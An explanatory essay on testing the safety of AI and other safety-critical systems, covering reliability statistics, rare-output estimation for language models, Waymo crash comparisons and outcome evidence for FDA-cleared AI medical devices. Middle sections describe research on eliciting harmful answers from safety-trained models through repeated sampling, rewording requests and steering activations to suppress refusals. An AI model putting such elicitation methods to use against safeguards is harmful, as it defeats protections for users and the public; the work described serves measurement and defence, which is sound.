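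Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. It also criticises this estimate, and similar ones from the technology supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo, for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

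Aviation regulators commonly set a much harder target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The bound then requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft about 342,000 years to fly.

### How engineers live with untestable requirements

A target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours makes sense given the size of a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets this target would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, which raises the overall risk.

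Industrial engineers express targets like this as safety integrity levels (SILs). The international standard IEC 61508 defines four. These are the limits for equipment in continuous use and the testing time they imply.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 342 years |
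| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,200 years |

Running 1,000 copies at once divides these times by 1,000, which makes testing feasible at the first three levels for a manufacturer willing to wait, but SIL 4 would still take 34 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at that level, yet also states that such high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

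The standard therefore also prescribes development practices, which become stricter at each level. These practices are sensible, but nobody knows how much reliability they add. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what following a level's practices proves about the finished system. A SIL 4 label on software is therefore better evidence that the manufacturer was diligent than that the software achieves a particular failure rate.

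Another approach is redundancy. If one component fails once in a million uses, two independent components will fail together once in a trillion, so engineers can test each component separately and multiply the failure rates. This works reasonably well for hardware that fails from wear. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli examine whether it works for design faults in software. They imagine three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that run once a second and vote on each output. Each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

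John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately will make mistakes on the same ones.

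A tester also can't show that versions fail independently by watching for joint failures. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the tester would conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

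Both papers conclude that testing before use cannot establish very high reliability for complex software. Cheap computing has since made long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini note in their 2011 article that the tester now has to trust the simulator and whatever decides which outputs are correct. They also disagree with engineers who took the argument as a reason to abandon failure probabilities for software, and with others who thought it justified certifying aircraft software without demonstrating its reliability. Neither position provides a way to find out which certification practices make accidents rarer. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that if nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, society can openly accept a lower level, as a political decision about risk, or keep the system out of use.

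### Why AI systems are harder to test

The zero-failure bound requires independent trials, but an AI system's failures tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models about 100,000 variants each of several school mathematics problems. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one OpenAI model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, and other values rarely caused failures.

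Related test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health study came from only 60 patient stories. Had there been no errors, 960 independent trials would have put the error rate below 0.3%. But if all versions of a story succeed or fail together, there are only 60 trials and the bound is 5%. The same problem arises when a developer adds a second language model to check the first. Multiplying the two models' failure rates gives the failure rate of the pair only if the models fail independently.

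The test inputs also have to resemble the inputs the system receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that machine learning methods have traditionally assumed a single, unchanging distribution of inputs, and that they break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". Conventional software has this weakness too, since the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. But a general-purpose chatbot has a much wider range of users and tasks.

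Some of those users are trying to make it fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. The same formula that makes testing difficult helps an attacker who can keep asking, because a failure with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 attempts.

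Attackers can also rephrase a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording, however many times, would have greatly underestimated the risk.

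Finally, the system keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on many inputs at once, so less of the old test record still applies. Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of this testing, but the National Academies consider current verification methods infeasible to scale to large general-purpose models.

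### Testing where failures are likely or costly

Testers can need far fewer trials if they choose them well. In the earlier example, one message in 200 to a triage chatbot describes an emergency. A random sample of 10,000 messages contains about 50 emergencies, and if the chatbot misses none of them, testers can put the rate of missed emergencies below 6%. If all 10,000 test messages describe emergencies and the chatbot misses none, they can put the rate below 0.03%. Testers then learn more about severe failures but give up information about harmless messages. This works if the test emergencies resemble real ones, including those that patients describe badly.

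Importance sampling applies the same idea when the tester doesn't know in advance which inputs cause failures. The tester searches for such inputs, tests them more often than they occur in use, and then gives them less weight to compensate. If a type of question appears ten times as often in the test as in ordinary use, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure.

Kim and colleagues used this method on their mathematics problems. Ordinary sampling needs about ten million trials to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within roughly 10%. Their method reduced the number of trials by a factor of up to 156, though in one case by less than 4. They also used it to distinguish two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

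The result depends on the search reaching every important region where failures occur. Kim and colleagues include some ordinary sampling so that every input can be drawn, but a short test can still miss a small cluster of failures. The estimate will then be too low and may look precise. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. The method has therefore been shown to work at error rates of around one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but the "five nines" in the paper's title (99.999% reliability) are still mostly a goal.

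Angell and colleagues sample unusual answers instead of unusual questions. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires the unsafe version to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, and an AI judge to recognise them. Auditors also need access to the model's weights.

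Some of the estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are much too small for anyone to check. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 answers per request, and by the zero-failure bound, even no failures in 10,000 answers would show only that the probability is below three in 10,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) provides some independent support for the approach. In its tests on small models, importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal calculations, and both beat ordinary sampling.

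When severity comes in degrees, testers can approach a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep those with the most severe results. They then generate variations of these prompts with results at least as severe, and repeat. The probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities at each stage, so if each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The researchers could estimate the final event's probability from as few as 200 evaluations. They tested 12 models for excessively long answers, and ten of those also for repetitive ones.

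This requires a scale on which mild failures lead towards severe ones. Answer length is such a scale, but dangerous advice may not have one, because a chatbot might go from good advice to lethal advice with no milder failures in between. The prompts were also artificial strings assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model's vocabulary was used. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their probabilities as rates in actual use. Replaying real conversations gives more realistic prompts, but the estimates are less precise when failures are very rare.

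### Using what is already known

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know that an earlier version ran safely for years, or that the same team built ten other reliable systems. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine such knowledge with a new test. In the simplest form of the model that Littlewood and Strigini use, prior knowledge counts as b hours of failure-free running. After a further t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another t hours is:

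(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)

With no prior knowledge, b is zero, and a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of running for another million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the tester has to start with prior knowledge worth 999,000 hours, so the test contributes a thousandth of the confidence.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, so somebody has to justify the prior. A good development record gives only limited support. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Even this assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing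 measure of similarity. An AI developer who relies on the previous model's record has the same problem, especially if the new model can do things the old one could not.

### Precursors and the tail

Another option is to measure something more common than the harm itself. RAND puts reported injuries on American roads at 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate of deaths. Just under 4 million miles without an injury would show that a driverless fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. Drawing a conclusion about deaths requires assuming that driverless cars have about the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers, which may not hold. Software that avoids nearly all low-speed collisions but occasionally misreads a motorway junction would have few injuries for each death, so its injury record would make it look safer than it is.

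For language models, a useful precursor is the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet produced one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. Two refused requests may look identical in a test report even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

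They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in n should exceed:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

Here a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. This means −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has halved from −6 to −3. Continuing to halve it gives a forecast of −1.5, or about 3%, for 10,000 queries and −0.75, or about 18%, for 100,000. Testers would therefore have warning of a serious problem after 1,000 queries that had probably produced no harmful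 answer.

Statistical theory partly justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three known patterns, and the line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Applying the line to language models relies on the empirical assumption that they fit this pattern.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general.

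The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

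A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to what a developer needs to know. The researchers sampled repeated answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast is precise enough for deciding which models need more testing, but hardly precise enough for certifying that a model is safe. The larger deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular chatbots answer billions of queries. Fitting a line to only ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

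The forecast depends above all on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst unseen query accurately, but they split their reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test queries and the unseen ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal changes the distribution, so a forecast fitted to last month's queries doesn't cover what that person will try next. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast continually from live queries, which would make it less vulnerable to such shifts.

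## Driverless cars and crash rates

Harm from driverless cars is better measured than harm from any other deployed AI system. People can count crashes, the cars log every mile, and researchers have used crash databases to study human driving for more than fifty years. Researchers can therefore measure harm by counting crashes as they occur, instead of forecasting it from a small sample.

It took several attempts to find a usable safety metric. American authorities collect figures on test drivers taking control and on crashes, but neither measures how safe a car is. Comparing driverless cars' crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers on similar roads works much better, though only one company publishes the mileage this requires.

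### Takeovers in testing

While a company is testing a self-driving car, a person usually sits behind the wheel. A disengagement occurs when that person takes control or the system stops driving. Under California's long-standing rules, companies reported their disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and these two figures can be used to calculate a disengagement rate.

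Disengagements per mile can't show which company's cars are safer. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have a lower rate than one with equally good software in central San Francisco. A company can also lower its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes the testing more dangerous. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the disengagement reports left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The DMV describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison. The metric also becomes unavailable when the public most needs one, after a company removes the test driver and nobody is left in the car to take over.

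### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021 the federal road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes in which automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. It doesn't require them to report miles driven, so the data can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates. A company with twice as many crashes as another may have driven ten times as far. Espeland (2026) presented statistics from these reports for NHTSA in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, with slides stating that "no safety claims are being made".

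The counts need a good deal of cleaning. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The 1,692 records described only 977 incidents, because companies filed updates and because the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported the same crashes. About a quarter of the incidents took place off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as when a parking gate came down on the car. Of the remaining 736, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 to the police.

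In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash. A fall in reports after that date could therefore come from the new rule rather than better driving.

Even without mileage data, researchers can compare the mix of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the companies' written accounts into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of the total for driverless cars, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on how serious an incident had to be to count. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

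None of this shows whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crash types and still crash twice as often as they do.

Jang also found that some of the usual signs of a severe crash are misleading for robotaxis. The reports contain 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so towing is poor evidence that a crash was severe.

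### Four mismatches and an evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues argue that these data are unsuitable for comparisons because authorities collected them for other purposes, such as finding defects. They identify four ways a measurement can fail to match the claim based on it, and propose an "evaluation contract" that states the claim's assumptions.

| Mismatch | Example from driving | What the contract must specify |
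|---|---|---|
| Construct | Treating a disengagement as a measure of unsafe driving | The capability of interest, and why the event represents it |
| Exposure | Comparing companies' crash counts without their miles | The number of opportunities for the event |
| Domain | Applying a record from city streets to freeways | The places and conditions the claim covers |
| Capture | Comparing robotaxi scrapes with police reports on human drivers | How people record events, who holds the data and who chose the comparison group |

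An evaluator should write the contract by working back from the decision to the evidence it needs. Ideally this happens before the system goes into service, because nobody can later recover exposure data that the operator never logged.

Lin and colleagues proposed the contract in a position paper and haven't tested it. It also sets no limits, so a company could fill in every line honestly and still have a dangerous car. The contract is useful because it lets readers see which claims a number doesn't support, and this matters even for the best crash statistics.

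### How to build a human benchmark

The best crash statistics come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. A national average for human drivers would be a poor comparison because crash risk varies widely by city and type of road. Waymo (2026) found that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Across the 50 largest urban areas, the fatal crash rate for human drivers was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

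To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and traffic volumes from the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This usually raises the estimate, since dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also use the same units. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous if it were compared with the first.

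Robotaxi companies report minor collisions that most people would never report to the police, so Waymo focuses on more severe outcomes that appear in both company and police records: any injury, airbag deployment, and serious injury or death.

NHTSA estimates that even injury crashes go unreported to the police 32% of the time. If that is right, the true injury crash rate for human drivers is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for the other two outcomes. The 32% is a national estimate that may be wrong for a particular city, and Waymo's confidence intervals don't include that uncertainty.

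Teoh and colleagues addressed the same problem by leaving the human figures unchanged and removing minor crashes from Waymo's. Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side, and at least two had to agree. This avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers don't report, but the judgements are subjective and the companies' accounts often lack detail.

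Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for time of day because the available traffic volumes are annual averages. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing the average driver would reduce crashes, but doesn't show whether the car drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

### Waymo's record

*Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano et al., 2023), an early peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covered driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. Waymo (2023) announced a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark. Over 7.1 million miles, that works out at three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. The journal version, published the next year, gave a reduction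 of 80%. One additional crash would explain the difference.

The figures are now much more reliable. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the benchmark of about 1,020 for human drivers. This comparison corrects for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%, with no such correction. Intersections contributed most to the improvement, with 15 injury crashes compared with a benchmark of 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, and these account for nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

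Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes they analysed. A smaller share of driverless crashes than human crashes injure someone, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, although empty robotaxis could also add traffic. Empty cars can't explain the airbag result, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

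The evidence on deaths is still limited. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for them because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The Waymos in the study had none in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about one over that distance, and a fleet with the same risk would have a one in three chance of having none.

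At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet just as dangerous would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so Waymo would need one or none to show a lower rate at the usual 5% significance level. (RAND's estimate of 275 million miles likewise assumed a fleet with no deaths.) Waymo reports crashes with serious injury or death as a single category, and has had about three, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. This is good evidence that its cars cause fewer serious injuries and deaths combined, but they could still be no better than people at avoiding deaths.

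### Who holds the data

Waymo counts the miles and writes the crash reports, and it also chose the benchmark. Lin and colleagues write that the people with the best access to the evidence often have the largest stake in the result. They don't think this makes the results invalid, since an outsider could not have calculated a rate without Waymo's mileage, but it makes independent replication important.

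The IIHS study is the closest thing to an audit. IIHS took human crashes from state databases and human mileage from the federal highway authorities, and decided for itself which Waymo crashes to count.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
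| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Same reduction, San Francisco only | 90% | 76% |

The crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are both more than twice as high in Waymo's analysis as in IIHS's. Waymo counts every alleged injury and corrects the human rate upwards, while IIHS excludes minor crashes and makes no correction. The two methods have different weaknesses, but their estimates of the overall reduction are almost the same.

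Agreement is weaker for individual cities. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets its cars use. For crashes of all severities, IIHS found a reduction of 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. The San Francisco figure may be too low, because many minor human crashes there seem to be missing from police records. More than half of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on very few miles.

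IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage and the written crash accounts. Those accounts can affect the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but Jang's language model classified only 7 that way based on the company's descriptions. Two of the IIHS researchers had also helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

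These are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages, but poor reasons to doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If the cars were no safer than people, Waymo would have had to report more than five times the miles they actually drove to produce the IIHS result, or hide about four out of every five injury crashes from a regulator that can investigate it.

The objection is much stronger for the rest of the industry. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't volunteer their driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, but outsiders can't calculate its crash rate without its mileage. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its crash rate, so Waymo's results can't represent driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues recommend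 that NHTSA require companies to report mileage by month and place. They also consider their method of reading every report by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang's language model is quicker but identified the type of crash correctly only 74% of the time.

### The freeway ban

In November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective November 11, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. It said the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent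 hazard" warning*).

A car inside a road closure is dangerous because the crew is on foot and relies on the barriers so that it doesn't have to watch for traffic. But a crash rate doesn't count a car that drives through without hitting anyone. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets. If it included freeways, the incursions would have slightly improved Waymo's rate, because they added miles and no crashes. Citing the 82% in defence of the freeway service would involve what Lin and colleagues call a construct mismatch and a domain mismatch.

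Four months earlier, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, had welcomed the IIHS study as a reason to judge these cars on data from millions of miles rather than on a viral video or an isolated incident (Smart Cities Dive). This is sensible advice for assessing a fleet's overall safety, but it applies less well to the construction closures, which were not isolated. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and the DMV acted when they recurred despite restrictions and corrective measures. Cars in a fleet also share software, so a fault in one is likely to be in many others.

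A safety metric for this hazard is the number of times cars enter closed work zones divided by the number of closures the fleet encounters. Miles driven would be a poor denominator, since a car can drive a long way without meeting a closure and then meet three in one night. Waymo's public figures don't include such a rate, and regulators had to act on individual incidents.

### From the whole car to its parts

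Engineers want to find faults before a car reaches the road, so they need to test its parts. A component metric, such as the share of pedestrians that the perception software detects, measures how well one part works. Ideally, a developer could set a limit for the whole car, such as a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles, and use it to work out what share of pedestrians the software may miss.

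There is no accepted method for turning a measure of a whole car's safety into pass marks for its components. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that safety is a property of the whole system, and that researchers are still working on how to measure it at that level and how to derive the pass marks from the result. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, assumes that engineers have already set safety requirements for the whole car, but it does not specify how to connect those requirements to the performance of a particular AI model.

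Two driverless cars with the same component score can pose very different risks on the road. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 1% of camera images. If the misses are random, the software will almost certainly detect the pedestrian in the next image, a fraction of a second later. But if the misses are concentrated on particular people, such as those in dark clothing at night, the software may miss one pedestrian in a hundred in every image. Whether the car hits that person then depends on its speed, its other sensors and what the pedestrian does.

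A driverless car can be unsafe even when none of its components is faulty. Nolte and colleagues describe a car passing a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. Even a perfect detector of visible pedestrians won't help if the car is going too fast to stop when the person appears. The engineers must first specify that hidden areas may contain people and that the car must slow down for these areas. They can then derive a requirement for the AI, for example that its training data include labelled hidden areas.

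Nolte and colleagues suggest linking the two levels through behavioural competencies, which are abilities the whole car must demonstrate, such as responding to a pedestrian it can't yet see. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware had 6 of the 14 competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. It did badly on both measures, but one weak system can't show how much a thirteenth or fourteenth competency would reduce crashes in a good one. The list of competencies also has to cover the right situations. A car could pass every test and still drive into a construction closure if the list didn't include one.

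## Medical AI and patient outcomes

Diagnostic software is only one part of a larger system, and a patient's health depends on what doctors and nurses do with the software's output. Medicine has long tested treatments on patients, and drug companies must run clinical trials before they can sell a new drug. Developers of medical AI, however, mostly report how often their software gives the right answer, and few have checked whether patients end up healthier.

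### What accuracy measures leave out

Developers usually report two figures:

sensitivity = patients with the condition whom the device flags ÷ all patients with the condition

specificity = patients without the condition whom the device does not flag ÷ all patients without the condition

Suppose a device has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients. The condition it detects is rare at hospital A and fairly common at hospital B.

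| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| True alarms | 95 | 950 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 68% |

The device correctly classifies 95% of patients at both hospitals. But about five in six alarms at hospital A are false, because the 5% error rate applies to 9,900 patients who don't have the condition. A device that never raised an alarm would correctly classify 99% of the patients there.

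Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one leads to. A radiologist can recheck a scan in about a minute. A needless biopsy is much worse, and nurses who hear five false alarms for every real one may start ignoring every alarm.

Many devices give a risk score instead of a yes or no. The score is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% turn out to have the condition. A device can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it reports double each patient's real risk, the ranking is still correct, but a doctor who treats everyone with a score above 20% will treat people whose real risk is just over 10%.

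Even a perfectly accurate device may not help patients. It helps only if it gives doctors new information early enough to act on, and if the treatment works.

### Three devices out of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence on patient outcomes for every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025.

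The researchers first ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, combining the names of devices and manufacturers with terms such as mortality and readmission. They then collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched PubMed again for papers linked to those numbers. Reviewers classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the main result it was designed to measure.

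The search linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. The paper describes these trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, but its table lists four as retrospective. Only 12 devices had results in the trial registry. The primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for the patient's health in 28 of the 34 trials, a process measure such as workflow in three, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in the other three.

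The search probably missed some trials, because it could not find studies that companies kept private and did not systematically look for unregistered ones. Other researchers have counted differently and found more. MedTech Dive reports an earlier count of 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, describes a review of 903 devices in which 505 had a clinical performance study at the time of clearance. Many devices have therefore been tested on clinical data, but evidence on patient outcomes is scarce, and the counts agree better on this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and also found patient outcomes for only three.

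Many of the other devices have a reasonable defence. More than three quarters of the 1,357 are for radiology, where software might sharpen an image or measure the volume of a heart chamber. Such a tool could affect survival only through a long series of decisions by other people. If 2% of patients die and a device would prevent one in 20 of those deaths, a randomised trial would need about 600,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

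Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that, after clearance, developers run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients. With the same 2% death rate, a trial of that size would reliably detect a benefit only if the device prevented about 70% of deaths. For most devices, a more sensible outcome to measure would be one closer to the software's task, such as how many patients went home with an untreated fracture.

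The claim that the devices pose little risk is harder to assess. The FDA sorts medical devices into three risk classes, and all 691 devices in the *Benefit-Risk* study were in the middle one. That class also includes powered wheelchairs, so being in it is weak evidence that a device poses little risk. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort their devices by risk or by how independently they act, and had no comparison group of devices without AI. Their study shows that outcome evidence is rare, but not how many devices lacked an outcome trial they needed.

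Companies have little reason to pay for trials that test whether their AI devices improve patient outcomes. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The earlier product may itself have had little testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not there is evidence of better outcomes, and that investors reward clearance. A company that ran a large trial would bear the cost alone, while its competitors could cite the tested product as the basis for their own clearance.

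### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

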